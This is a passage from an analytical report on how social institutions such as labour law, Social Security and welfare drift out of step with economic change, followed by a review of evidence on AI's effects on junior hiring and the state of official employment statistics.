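In labour law, the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gave most private-sector workers the right to organise and obliged employers to bargain with a union that a majority of their workers had chosen. Bargaining takes place firm by firm, and employers who interfere in union elections face negligible penalties. Congress has revised the Act only twice, most recently in 1959. Unions and their allies tried and failed to change it in 1978 and 2009. Bills in 1992 and 1994 had majority support in both houses, but a minority in the Senate used the filibuster to prevent a vote on them.

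Union membership peaked at about a third of all workers in the 1940s. By 2018, 6.4 percent of private-sector workers were union members. Comparing these two groups somewhat overstates the decline, but it was still steep. Galvin and Hacker link the decline to stagnant wages and to workers' greater exposure to abuse and wage theft.

The old law also kept states from replacing it. The Supreme Court has long held that the Act overrides state rules on anything it "arguably" covers. States can write their own bargaining laws only for workers the Act leaves out, such as public employees, farm workers and independent contractors, so most private-sector workers have been stuck with the federal system.

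States turned instead to employment law, which sets minimum standards and gives individual workers a right to sue. But some union contracts send grievances to private arbitration, so union members can't use their new state rights. Some economists also argue that workers have less reason to join a union if the law provides the same protection for free. Worker centres and similar groups, known as "alt-labor", began to represent workers unions had struggled to reach, such as day labourers, taxi drivers and domestic workers. These groups now compete with unions for scarce funding. None of this has hurt employers enough to change their minds about reform.

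Galvin and Hacker set out to trace the effects of drift, so their study does not show how much of the fall in membership the outdated law caused. Unions have also shrunk in many rich countries with different labour laws.

Health care began in much the same way. After 1965, attempts at a large expansion of coverage failed for 45 years, while job-based private insurance eroded. Between 2000 and 2007, the share of workers with insurance from their employer fell by almost ten percentage points. But here the drift eventually hurt those who had gained from it, as insurers lost customers and hospitals treated more patients who could not pay. Louder calls for a single public insurer also made the industry fear an outcome worse than a compromise. Large parts of it chose to negotiate, and in 2010 Congress passed a reform that kept private insurance.

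Welfare drifted in the other direction. Aid to Dependent Children, later renamed Aid to Families with Dependent Children, began in 1935 as a small programme for poor single mothers who did not work. The number of families on it more than tripled between 1962 and 1982 and had quintupled by 1995. With Congress deadlocked, states asked for permission to run their own versions, and 43 had received it by President Clinton's first term. Their experiments showed that reform was politically possible and served as templates for the 1996 law, which Congress passed after Republicans won both houses.

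Disability insurance grew too, from 0.18 percent of the workforce in 1957 to 4.7 percent in 2016. Its founders had expected medical tests to show who could not work, but many later claims involved pain or mental illness, which such tests often cannot settle. Congress left the programme's design in place and in 1990 passed the Americans with Disabilities Act, which bans discrimination and rests on a different idea of disability. The two laws still conflict. Some employers have argued that they need not accommodate former employees who receive disability benefits, because those people must be unable to work.

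The groups that lost from drift fared differently. The National Welfare Rights Organization split over strategy and went bankrupt in 1975. Groups that spoke for women and children survived by finding new allies, including anti-abortion groups that feared benefit limits would encourage abortions. Industrial unions defended workplace health insurance long after it had begun to shrink, partly because they could deliver it to their members. Business groups that had opposed disability insurance from the start mostly gave up. Complaints from organised groups could therefore mislead an observer, because the group that represents the people worst affected may defend the failing system or disappear.

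### Partnership law in the Middle East

The economist Timur Kuran describes a much longer delay in *The Long Divergence* (2011). He argues that Islamic law on inheritance and partnership served traders well in the Middle Ages but later kept Middle Eastern businesses small.

A partnership under this law ended when any partner died. At least two-thirds of the dead partner's estate went to relatives in fixed shares, so the survivors had to settle with all of the heirs before they could carry on. Each additional partner made it more likely that the partnership would end early. If each merchant has a 3 percent chance of dying in a given year, the chance that all partners survive a five-year venture is 74 percent for two partners and 22 percent for ten.

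Merchants sensibly kept their partnerships small and brief, so there was little demand for tradable shares, elaborate accounts or companies with a legal existence of their own. Western Europeans had started with similar contracts, but their inheritance customs varied more, and some of those customs kept a fortune with one heir. By the early 1600s, the English and the Dutch were trading with Asia through joint-stock companies that could outlive their founders. The Ottoman Empire adopted a commercial code based on French law in 1850, roughly 250 years later.

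The failure became visible only by comparison with Europe. No measurement made inside the region would have given a clear warning, because partnerships kept forming, trading and dissolving as they always had, and nobody there had seen the kind of business that was missing.

Other historians dispute the cause. Şevket Pamuk, an economic historian of the Ottoman Empire, has shown that the state readily changed its institutions for taxation, land and borrowing when this served its interests. On this view, the old commercial rules lasted because the merchants who would have gained from new ones had little political influence. Ottoman courts could also be flexible about religious law, and they allowed charitable foundations to lend at interest. Kuran can reply that merchants were weak partly because their businesses were small. But the rules and the merchants' political weakness coexisted for centuries,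 so it is very hard to say how much each contributed.

### Social Security: a shortfall that everyone saw coming

Social Security, the American public pension programme, is the best test of whether early warning leads to early repair. It pays most benefits out of current payroll taxes, so it needs enough workers for each pensioner. Its trustees report to Congress every year. Since 1965, they have published projections covering the next 75 years (Huston 2023, *Social Security*).

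In 1977 Congress slowed the growth of Social Security benefits and raised revenue, expecting this to keep the programme in balance for about 50 years. Three years later, after the economy did worse than expected, the trustees warned that the retirement fund would be unable to pay full benefits by early 1982. Congress first let the fund borrow from other trust funds. In 1983 it passed a larger reform that reduced benefits, raised more revenue and brought more workers into the system.

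That reform turned a 75-year deficit of 1.82 percent of the earnings subject to the tax into a surplus of 0.02 percent, according to the historical appendix to the Social Security Trustees' *2025 OASDI Trustees Report* (2025). Every report since 1983 has shown a deficit. The first ones were small, and until 1990 the official test counted the programme as balanced if its income was within 5 percent of its costs. But by the mid-1990s the trustees expected the reserves to run out in about 2030, as a chart in Mother Jones' *The Social Security Trust Fund Will Reach Zero in 2035* (2019) shows. The date moved later during the booms that followed and earlier again after the recession of 2007–2009.

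The Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (June 2026) projects that the retirement fund will run out in 2032. Its income would then cover 78 percent of benefits. If Congress let the retirement and disability funds share their money, the two together would last until 2034. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Projects Social Security Nearing Insolvency* (September 2026) reports a newer Congressional Budget Office projection that the retirement fund will run out by the middle of 2032.

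The forecasts have been good enough to act on. Huston compared the projections made since 1983 with what happened. Fifteen years ahead, the trustees' projections of the programme's costs as a share of taxable earnings were off by an average of about 5 percent. Their projections of the reserve relative to yearly costs were off by an average of about 40 percent. The reserve is harder to predict because it depends on the gap between two large sums. In 2025 the programme took in $1,449 billion and spent $1,609 billion, a gap of $160 billion. A 1 percent error in forecasting spending would have caused a 10 percent error in the gap, and such errors add up year after year. The run-out date gets the most attention, but it is much less certain than the trend in costs.

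Congress has nevertheless passed no comparable reform since 1983. One reason is scepticism about the projections. The 1977 repair was supposed to last half a century but failed within five years, and Huston notes that some doubt persists. Judging from the record, I think a stronger reason is who would have to pay for a reform and when.

Raising taxes or cutting benefits would have hurt identifiable voters at once. Social Security has spent more than its total income since 2021, but its reserve has covered the difference, so pensioners have so far received their full benefits. When Congress acted in 1983, the retirement fund was already borrowing to pay its bills.

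Delay has made the eventual repair larger. Social Security's 75-year deficit is now 4.42 percent of taxable earnings, up from 3.82 percent a year earlier. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026) calls it the largest in nearly half a century and 2.3 times the figure projected in 2010. The Social Security Trustees attribute the latest increase mainly to lowering their assumed birth rate from 1.90 to 1.75 children per woman. They also say that if Congress waits until the reserves are gone, fewer generations will bear larger changes.

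### The cases side by side

The delays below run from the earliest reasonably clear sign. Several of the starting dates are matters of judgement.

| Case | Assumption that failed | Earliest measurable sign | Who noticed | Delay | What ended it or prevented repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workplace accidents | Accidents are rare and someone is at fault | Growth of industrial employment, 1850–70 | Injured workers, then state commissions | About 50 years | Employers and insurers came to favour reform |
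| British seats | Boroughs with seats are important places | Boroughs with almost no residents | Locke in 1689, Pitt in 1785 | 143 years from Locke's complaint | Unrest and a threat to create new peers |
| Tennessee districts | Legislators will redraw their own districts | Missed deadline of 1911 | Voters in the larger counties | 51 years | A federal court ruling |
| US labour law | Workers can organise firm by firm | Falling union membership after the 1940s | Unions, with a major reform bill in 1978 | 48 years since that bill, unrepaired | Opponents block bills in Congress |
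| US health care | Jobs provide insurance | Falling workplace coverage | Unions and reform groups | More than 20 years | The health industry began to lose from drift |
| US welfare | Few mothers will need support | Rising caseload from 1962 | Politicians of both parties, state governments | About 34 years | State experiments and the 1994 election |
| US disability insurance | Medical tests show who cannot work | Rising share of claims that tests cannot settle | Economists and officials | Decades, no redesign | Divided reformers, and less financial pressure |
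| Middle Eastern partnerships | Small, brief partnerships are enough | Joint-stock companies in Europe, about 1600 | Ottoman reformers of the 1800s | About 250 years | A commercial code on the French model |
| US Social Security | There are enough workers for each pensioner | Long-range deficits after 1983 | The programme's own trustees | More than 40 years, unrepaired | Benefits still arrive in full |

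### Earlier attempts at general monitoring

Each of these cases concerns one institution. On three occasions, the US government set up a body to look for such problems more widely.

In 1929 President Herbert Hoover appointed a committee of social scientists to survey how American life was changing. The economist Wesley Mitchell chaired it and Ogburn directed the research. Their report, *Recent Social Trends in the United States*, came out in January 1933 and filled about 1,500 pages with statistics on subjects from population to family life and government. It reflected Ogburn's theory of cultural lag. By then the country was deep in the Depression, and Hoover had lost re-election and was about to leave office. The historian Charles Beard complained that the researchers had piled up facts without saying what they meant.

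Ogburn later directed a government study of new inventions, *Technological Trends and National Policy* (1937). It correctly identified television, plastics and the mechanical cotton picker as important but missed nuclear energy, antibiotics and radar. A monitor that starts from a list of promising technologies will miss any that are not on it, which is a reason to also measure the conditions institutions depend on.

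The second attempt followed a wave of alarm about automation. In March 1964 a group of academics and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution*, warning that computers and automatic machines were breaking the link between jobs and income. That August, Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Its members included the economist Robert Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and IBM head Thomas Watson Jr.

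The commission reported in February 1966. It concluded that technology was eliminating particular jobs but not the overall need for work, and it blamed earlier high unemployment mainly on weak demand. It still recommended a minimum income for families, public jobs for people who could not find other work, and a system of "social accounts" to track how the country was doing. Unemployment fell from 5.0 to 3.8 percent while the commission worked, and Congress enacted neither the income guarantee nor the accounts. The commission was right about the labour market of its day, but the fall in unemployment removed the political pressure to build a system that could have tested later whether technology was reducing the need for work.

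Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise its committees on the effects of technology. A board with equal numbers of members from each party and each chamber oversaw it. The office produced about 750 reports, including studies of factory automation in 1984 and office automation in 1985. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, they cut its funding as part of a drive to shrink government. It closed in September 1995, though Congress never repealed the law that created it.

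The office mostly studied subjects that committees asked about, and each study was separate. Hoover's committee and the automation commission dissolved after they reported. None of the three tracked a fixed set of indicators for decades, so they left no record of how often a given warning sign turned out to matter.

### What cases chosen in hindsight leave out

Historians usually find these cases by starting from a failure and looking back for warning signs, so they rarely count the times when the same signs appeared and no failure followed.

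A historian who studies only failed institutions can overrate a warning sign. Suppose a country has 1,000 institutions, 50 of which are becoming obsolete. The sign appears in 45 of those 50, which would look excellent to the historian, but it also appears in 190 of the 950 healthy ones. Of the 235 institutions with the sign, only 45, or 19 percent, are becoming obsolete.

The automation scare of the early 1960s was a false alarm, at least for its own time, and warnings about disability insurance may have been another. In 2006 the economists David Autor and Mark Duggan described the program's growth as "a fiscal crisis unfolding". Ten years later the share of people receiving benefits was close to its peak, and the trustees now expect the disability fund to pay full benefits through 2100. Congress helped by moving some payroll tax revenue into the fund from 2016 to 2018, but it never carried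 out the fundamental redesign that critics had called for.

The choice of cases also distorts the delays. Historians are more likely to write about a mismatch that lasted a century than one that legislators fixed in five years. Galvin and Hacker chose long and serious cases of drift, but included a milder one, mortgage lending to women, for comparison. In the 1960s, American lenders still treated women as bad risks, although more women were working and the evidence suggested that they were safer borrowers than men. Women's groups pressed regulators, courts and Congress, and in 1974 Congress banned sex discrimination in lending. Cases like this suggest that the typical delay is shorter than the table shows. On the other hand, histories omit mismatches that nobody has noticed, and the delays in labour law and Social Security are still growing.

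A fairer sample would include institutions regardless of how they turned out. For example, the Social Security Act of 1935 created old-age pensions, unemployment insurance and aid to dependent children, along with smaller programmes for public health and for blind people. A researcher could follow each programme from the start, record each warning sign in the year it appeared, and count how many were false alarms.

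## Studies of jobs and AI use: how far the economy has changed

The automation scare of the early 1960s came to nothing largely because the labour market had not changed in the way people feared. Today, too, the first step has to be checking whether the labour market has changed. If people still find jobs, earn wages and pay tax on them much as they did in 2019, AI has not made an unemployment office obsolete, though the office may have many faults.

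None of the main studies has found that AI reduced total employment. Several have found that firms hired fewer young people for the kinds of work AI does well. Researchers disagree about how large this drop in hiring is and how much of it AI caused. The studies' data mostly end between late 2024 and mid-2026, so the findings reflect what employers did with weaker systems than those now on sale.

### Young workers in American payroll records

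The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for American firms that together employ more than 26 million workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026, at firms that stayed in the data throughout. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using ratings made with GPT-4 of how far language models could do each occupation's tasks. They then compared each group's employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

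Between 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed occupations in 2022, there were 89 by June 2026, compared with the 110 there would have been if those occupations had kept pace with the rest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report this difference as a 19 percent shortfall, up from 15 percent in July 2025. Roughly half of the shortfall comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that 19 percent of jobs were lost.

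Employment of older workers, aged 35 to 49, grew by about 10 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations. If demand for these occupations had simply collapsed, employment of their experienced workers should have fallen too.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Separations, which include dismissals and resignations, fell across the whole labour market after 2022. Among young workers, the drop was no smaller in highly exposed jobs than in jobs with little exposure. Base pay hardly diverged, although the payroll data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

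Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at how people use AI in each occupation, using the Anthropic Economic Index, in which the AI company Anthropic publishes statistics on what people ask its chatbot Claude to do. The index separates requests that hand a task over to Claude from requests in which a person works on the task with Claude's help. In occupations where handing tasks over was one standard deviation more common, employment growth among the youngest workers was about 10 percentage points lower. Working with Claude's help was not associated with losses, and among workers over 40 it was associated with slightly faster growth. This is the paper's best evidence that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason a general slump in office work would be worse in occupations where people hand tasks over to Claude.

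The gap may not be this large across the whole country. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 percentage points in the ADP data, but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large household survey by the Census Bureau. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, but differ in education, health and public administration. The finding is therefore most reliable for the private office jobs where many graduates start their careers.

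### Firms that adopted AI

The ADP records show each worker's occupation but not whether the employer uses AI. Denmark has data on both. Forty-one percent of Danish firms use AI, the highest share in the European Union and about twice the average.

In *Prompting Change* (2026), Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, economists at the Danish central bank, linked the Danish statistical office's survey of about 4,000 firms to monthly employment records. They compared firms that first reported using AI in 2023 with firms in the same industry and size class that had never used it, adjusting for each firm's earlier employment trend. Over two years, employment at the adopters fell about 8 percent below that trend. The shortfall came from reduced hiring and mainly affected highly educated workers and those under 30. Average wages did not change. When the economists reweighted the non-adopters to resemble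 the adopters more closely, the estimated employment shortfall rose to about 14 percent.

The trend is a weak point in this method. If the adopters had grown unusually fast during the pandemic, extending their trend would set a target that they were likely to miss with or without AI.

The Danish and American results appear to conflict on which kind of job declined. Bonin and colleagues found the decline in Danish jobs they describe as "highly augmentation exposed", meaning jobs in which AI assists the worker, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues found it in American jobs where AI takes over tasks. The Danish slides also use the label "AI-substitutable" for the same breakdown, so the conflict may come from different definitions. Until someone resolves this, a monitor should not assume that jobs in which AI assists the worker are safe.

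*Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, an earlier Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, ruled out effects of chatbots larger than 2 percent on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations to administrative records that ran to December 2024. By then, most employers in those occupations had encouraged or organised the use of chatbots, and new AI-related tasks were widespread.

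Part of the difference arises because a study that follows people with jobs cannot detect harm to people who never got one. But Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect on whole workplaces, where a fall in hiring should have shown up. Their data end earlier and concern chatbots, whereas Bonin and colleagues used the statistical office's survey, which covers AI more broadly. Either difference might account for the gap between zero and 8 percent, but nobody has yet shown which does.

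Evidence from other countries leans towards no effect. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues studied more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the United States. Comparing firms that adopt AI with those that don't can mislead, because a firm's success may lead it to adopt AI. The economists therefore predicted each European firm's adoption from the adoption rates of similar American firms. They estimate that AI raised output per worker by 4 percent without reducing employment. This result does not rule out fewer openings for beginners, because a firm can replace beginners with experienced workers without changing its headcount.

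### The jobs that never appeared

The figure of 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs in America, mentioned earlier, comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US, a non-profit that prepares workers for AI. The report found that the shortfall came from reduced hiring. The payroll data and the study by Danish central bank economists also show reduced hiring, which makes it the best-supported finding in this literature.

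The figure of 1.5 million is less certain because it depends on a projection. Irwin and Brown's chart shows it as the gap between actual white-collar employment, about 31.9 million, and the 33.4 million it would have reached had it kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. If the sector's normal growth had slowed by half a percentage point a year after 2019, for any reason, the gap would shrink to about 400,000.

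The report also gives figures that do not depend on a projection. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. The average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, so part of the drop may be a return to normal.

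AI companies help pay for some of this research. The partners of RAISE US include Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, according to Kelly Education, a staffing company. ADP is also a founding member, and it supports the Stanford laboratory that published the payroll study. These ties do not make the numbers wrong, and AI companies have reasons both to advertise and to play down what their products can replace.

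### Why the totals look calm

Studies of whole economies have mostly found stability. Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale measured how the mix of occupations in the American workforce changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Large-scale automation by AI should have reduced the share of workers in the most vulnerable occupations. Their Brookings article, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, reports that this share had not fallen and describes the labour market as broadly stable. More than a year later, in October 2026, Goodger and Wierzbicka wrote that aggregate data still did not show immediate displacement.

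This is compatible with a sharp fall among the young, because the affected group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and about 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. An 11 percent fall in those jobs removes at most

0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11 ≈ 0.006,

or 0.6 percent of all employment, over three and a half years. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent in that time. A national total could not reveal the loss, even with perfect data.

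Young people who are not hired in exposed occupations also find work elsewhere. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed work offset most of the decline in exposed occupations, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 2 percent.

The Danish results add another reason. Employment at firms that never adopted AI grew faster than expected, and young workers as a whole did no worse than others. If adopters employ 4 percent fewer people than they otherwise would, and equally large non-adopters hire all of those people, the non-adopters grow by 4 percent and the gap between the two groups is 8 percent, even though no job has disappeared. Bonin and colleagues suggest that something like this is happening, because AI has spread slowly compared with ordinary movement between jobs. It could not continue once nearly all firms had adopted AI, because few non-adopters would be left to hire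 people.

Payroll taxes depend on total employment, and so far these studies give no reason to think that AI has reduced it. But a small group can lose access to unemployment insurance if its members can no longer get insured jobs, even while total employment looks healthy.

### What else could explain the decline

According to Fortune (2026), critics objected to the payroll study as soon as its first version appeared in August 2025. Both critics and defenders have difficulty isolating AI's effect because much else changed for office workers around the same time. The US central bank began to raise interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped. Remote work had made it harder to train beginners and easier to move their jobs abroad.

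Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in some other respect. The table gives their estimates, from a sample of firms going back to 2018, of how much employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

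| Occupations made comparable in | Relative change, percentage points | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | −19.5 to 1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19.2 to 3.2 |

Interest rates appear to explain nothing here, but the measure of sensitivity to rates predates 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher borrowing costs affect a software company. The Census Bureau working paper mentioned earlier used another method and found that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the fall. A larger role is less likely, because the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to come down.

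A correction after the pandemic hiring boom is a better rival explanation. In 2020, the relative employment of young workers in exposed occupations rose about 13 points above its 2018–19 level. That gain had disappeared by November 2022, but relative employment then fell about another 17 points, which a simple correction would not explain. The boom may still be having an indirect effect. Few people have been changing jobs, so the experienced staff whom firms hired in 2021 may hold positions that would normally have opened up for beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also appears in jobs that do not require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, where hiring patterns differ less between exposed and unexposed work.

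The effects of offshoring are hard to separate from those of AI because both mostly affect work that someone can do entirely on a computer. The best available test is to examine AI-exposed jobs that people have to do on site, such as bank tellers and receptionists. Young workers' employment weakened in those jobs too, so offshoring and remote work cannot be the only causes. However, Lambert and Schindler (2026) used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI exposure and junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis on payroll data, the link with AI remained.

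Controlling for education changes the estimate the most, since comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves it and leaves it statistically uncertain. This may be because something other than AI hurt young graduates, such as lost learning during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at exactly what colleges teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates. But among occupations with few graduates, employment of young people fell in the most exposed and rose in the least exposed, which favours AI as the explanation.

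AI has therefore probably contributed to the fall in junior hiring, but nobody yet knows whether it caused most of the fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive rather than causal.

### Exposure mistaken for displacement

An occupation's exposure score describes its tasks, but much public alarm treats the score as the occupation's risk of disappearing. Employment also depends on who does the tasks, what the employer saves, and whether customers buy more when the work becomes cheaper. In the payroll data, the same two groups of occupations, with the same scores, lost 11 percent of their youngest workers and gained about 10 percent among those aged 35 to 49.

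In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, introduced a measure called "observed exposure". It counts the tasks that a language model could in theory speed up and that people actually use Claude for at work, with more weight on uses that automate the task. Observed exposure was far below theoretical exposure. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022, but they found tentative signs of slower hiring of young workers.

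Observed exposure is a better measure of what AI is doing now, but it gives later warning. Theoretical exposure changes before firms adopt anything, so it gives plenty of notice but produces many false alarms. Observed exposure would produce fewer, but it rises only after employers have begun to change how they work.

### Asking people and reading their chats

Researchers can find out who uses AI either by asking workers and firms or by looking at the records of the companies that supply it.

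Survey estimates of AI use depend heavily on the question asked. The US Census Bureau's business survey found that 5 to 6 percent of firms used AI in 2024. It asked whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services, so a builder who used a chatbot to write emails could truthfully say no. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, recorded a rise from 8 to 20 percent of enterprises between 2023 and 2025. But a European Central Bank survey found that almost 90 percent of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, along with 60 percent of those with fewer than ten, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026). The central bank's economists stressed that firms can use free online tools without investing in AI. A wider definition of AI use probably explains most of the difference, since adoption among small firms is unlikely to have tripled in a few months.

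Each of these series can still show a trend if its question stays the same, but combining them would produce a large, meaningless increase.

Questions about AI's effects are even harder to answer. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, more than 90 percent of firms reported that AI had not changed their headcount over three years, according to AI News (2026). A manager can easily report a dismissal but may not think of a vacancy the firm never opened as an effect of AI, so this kind of survey will tend to miss damage that comes through reduced hiring. It also counts a small firm the same as a large one unless the researchers weight the answers by employment.

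Surveys also measure how much workers worry about losing their jobs to AI. The European Commission found in 2026 that 41 percent of European workers who use AI were somewhat or very concerned that it would displace them, as Goodger and Wierzbicka report. This worry is worth tracking because it can affect how people vote and what they study. However, it does not measure the risk of displacement, and the sample excludes people who cannot find a first job.

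Usage records avoid the faulty memories and vague questions that can distort surveys. The Anthropic Economic Index matches millions of conversations to a standard American list of occupational tasks, so it can show changes in use by state and within months. In the states that use Claude most relative to their workforce, employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19 percent, a larger drop than in other states.

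However, the index covers only Anthropic's customers. If programmers prefer Claude and marketing staff prefer ChatGPT, it will overstate AI use in programming. The March 2025 release also covered only the consumer application, whereas later releases added the interface through which businesses build Claude into their own software. A rise in automation between the two could mean only that Anthropic had started to count business customers. Claude classifies the conversations, so an error in its judgement would affect the whole series. The index omits tasks with too few conversations, which makes rare occupations look untouched by AI.

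The index also cannot show who is using the AI. A request for a contract might come from a lawyer, or from a shopkeeper who would once have paid a lawyer to write it. Only the shopkeeper's request takes work away from lawyers, and no employment survey of law firms would record why they lost it.

Anthropic decides what to publish and when, and it could stop. Goodger and Wierzbicka point out that only AI providers can collect comprehensive usage data, and that these companies gain when people assume that AI at work is inevitable. They propose a legal duty to give researchers access, so that outsiders can check reported adoption against actual use.

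### The four signals from Brussels

This scattered evidence led to the Brussels workshop of June 2026, where two research organisations, the European Policy Centre and the Open Markets Institute, asked participants to rank measures for an EU-wide monitoring system. Participants complained that people confuse exposure with displacement and treat firms' spending on AI and hopes for it as evidence of results. The studies above suggest how early each of the four top-ranked measures would move and what could mislead an observer.

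| Measure | When it would move | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancies for junior staff | Early, before employment falls | Employers advertise jobs they do not intend to fill, and the boom of 2021–22 inflates the baseline |
| AI exposure and adoption by occupation | Before or during changes in work | Exposure is not job loss, and adoption depends on the question asked |
| Changes in firm structure due to AI, such as fewer juniors per manager | As firms reorganise | Remote work and low staff turnover can have the same effect |
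| Labour share of national income | Late, after changes in pay or employment have added up | Profits and wages also shift with the business cycle and the mix of industries |

AI has made vacancy counts less reliable. Writing a job advertisement now takes almost no effort, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that employers therefore post more jobs they are less serious about filling. A fall in junior vacancies would be more convincing if payroll records also showed fewer hires in the same occupations.

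The labour share is the only one of the four that bears directly on how welfare systems raise money. If it fell for several years while payroll tax rates stayed the same, those taxes would raise less for benefit funds relative to the size of the economy. The fall alone would not show that AI was the cause. Firm structure is better for that, because researchers can compare firms that use AI with similar firms that do not, as the Danish economists did.

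All four describe the economy, but whether an institution fails also depends on its rules. A fall in junior hiring matters less to young people in a country that pays benefits to jobseekers without a work record. The ranking would need a second measure, such as the share of jobseekers who qualify for benefits, to show that an institution no longer fits the economy.

### The condition of official statistics

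Researchers used data from a payroll company because the public surveys are too small. Suppose a household survey finds 400 young workers in a group of exposed occupations. Chance alone will often move that count by 5 percent either way. Two separate surveys would have to differ by about 14 percent to give reasonable confidence in a real change. A fall of 11 percent, the size that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, could therefore be mistaken for chance variation. When they repeated their analysis with the US government's monthly household survey, the results were too noisy to settle much.

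The response rate of that survey also fell, from about 90 percent in the early 2010s to under 70 percent by 2025. The rate for Britain's equivalent, the Labour Force Survey, dropped below 20 percent in 2023, and the Office for National Statistics suspended its publication for several months. A low response rate shrinks the sample and can also bias the results. If young people who are out of work and living with their parents are harder to reach than office workers, the survey will understate how many young people are out of work, and a larger sample would not correct that.

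Budget pressure and political conflict have also made employment harder to track. The White House asked Congress to cut the Bureau of Labor Statistics' budget by about 8 percent for the 2026 fiscal year. Then a government shutdown stopped data collection, and the Bureau released no household employment figures for October 2025, as Georgia CEO's *Nearly One-in-Four Workers 'Functionally Unemployed,' Says Ludwig Institute* (2026) notes. One missing month matters little when measuring a slow trend but is a serious gap when trying to date a sudden change.

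The American Community Survey is much larger than the monthly survey, but it comes out once a year, and the Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration for the 2024 edition. The Bureau advises users to compare percentages between years rather than totals, although a study of whether an occupation has gained or lost workers needs totals. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted respondents without the Bureau's weights, the gap between exposed and unexposed young workers rose from 2.2 to 4.7 percentage points, so the revision had changed the estimate by about as much as the weighted gap itself.

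Official job categories also lag. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* warns that standard labour data are poor at capturing work that new technologies create. Monitoring based on old job titles will record every programming job lost but may file the people who now supervise AI systems under "other", which would make the economy look more damaged than it is.

Private data fill some of these gaps. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* publishes monthly ADP payroll figures by age and AI exposure, which anyone can download. The underlying records are confidential, and about 30 percent of them lacked a job title before the researchers filled in what they could. Firms' names are hidden, so nobody can match the records to data on which employers use AI. The dashboard also depends on ADP's willingness to keep sharing its data.

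Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data would be frequent records of every job in the country, including the worker's age and occupation. Denmark's records come close. In the United States, employers already report each worker's wages to the state every quarter for unemployment insurance, but most states do not ask for the worker's occupation. Adding occupation would give researchers a far larger sample than any survey, without having to interview anyone. California has begun to use its unemployment claims to track job losses linked to AI. In Europe, Goodger and Wierzbicka want live dashboards in place of occasional reports, and the Commission has promised an expert group to identify better early-warning tools.

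## Benefit and tax records: signs that welfare systems no longer fit

Benefit records show who receives help and how much, and tax records show whether wages still pay for it. Payroll data can show that firms hire fewer beginners, but not whether the welfare system still helps the people who aren't hired. Governments collect benefit and tax records on every case, so these records avoid the small samples and falling response rates of surveys, but people whom the rules exclude usually don't appear in them.

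### Who can claim in the United States

American states run unemployment insurance within federal limits, and they differ widely in how much a claimant must have earned in the base period. In 2023 the minimum was $130 in Hawaii and $8,103 in Arizona, with a median of $2,500, as Cramer and Nunn report in *Understanding Eligibility and Take-Up in State Unemployment Insurance Programs* (2026). People who resign or are fired for misconduct usually get nothing. Claimants have to keep looking for work, and payments stop after a maximum number of weeks, traditionally 26. By spring 2025, Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina paid for only 12 weeks, and eight other states also paid for fewer than 26.

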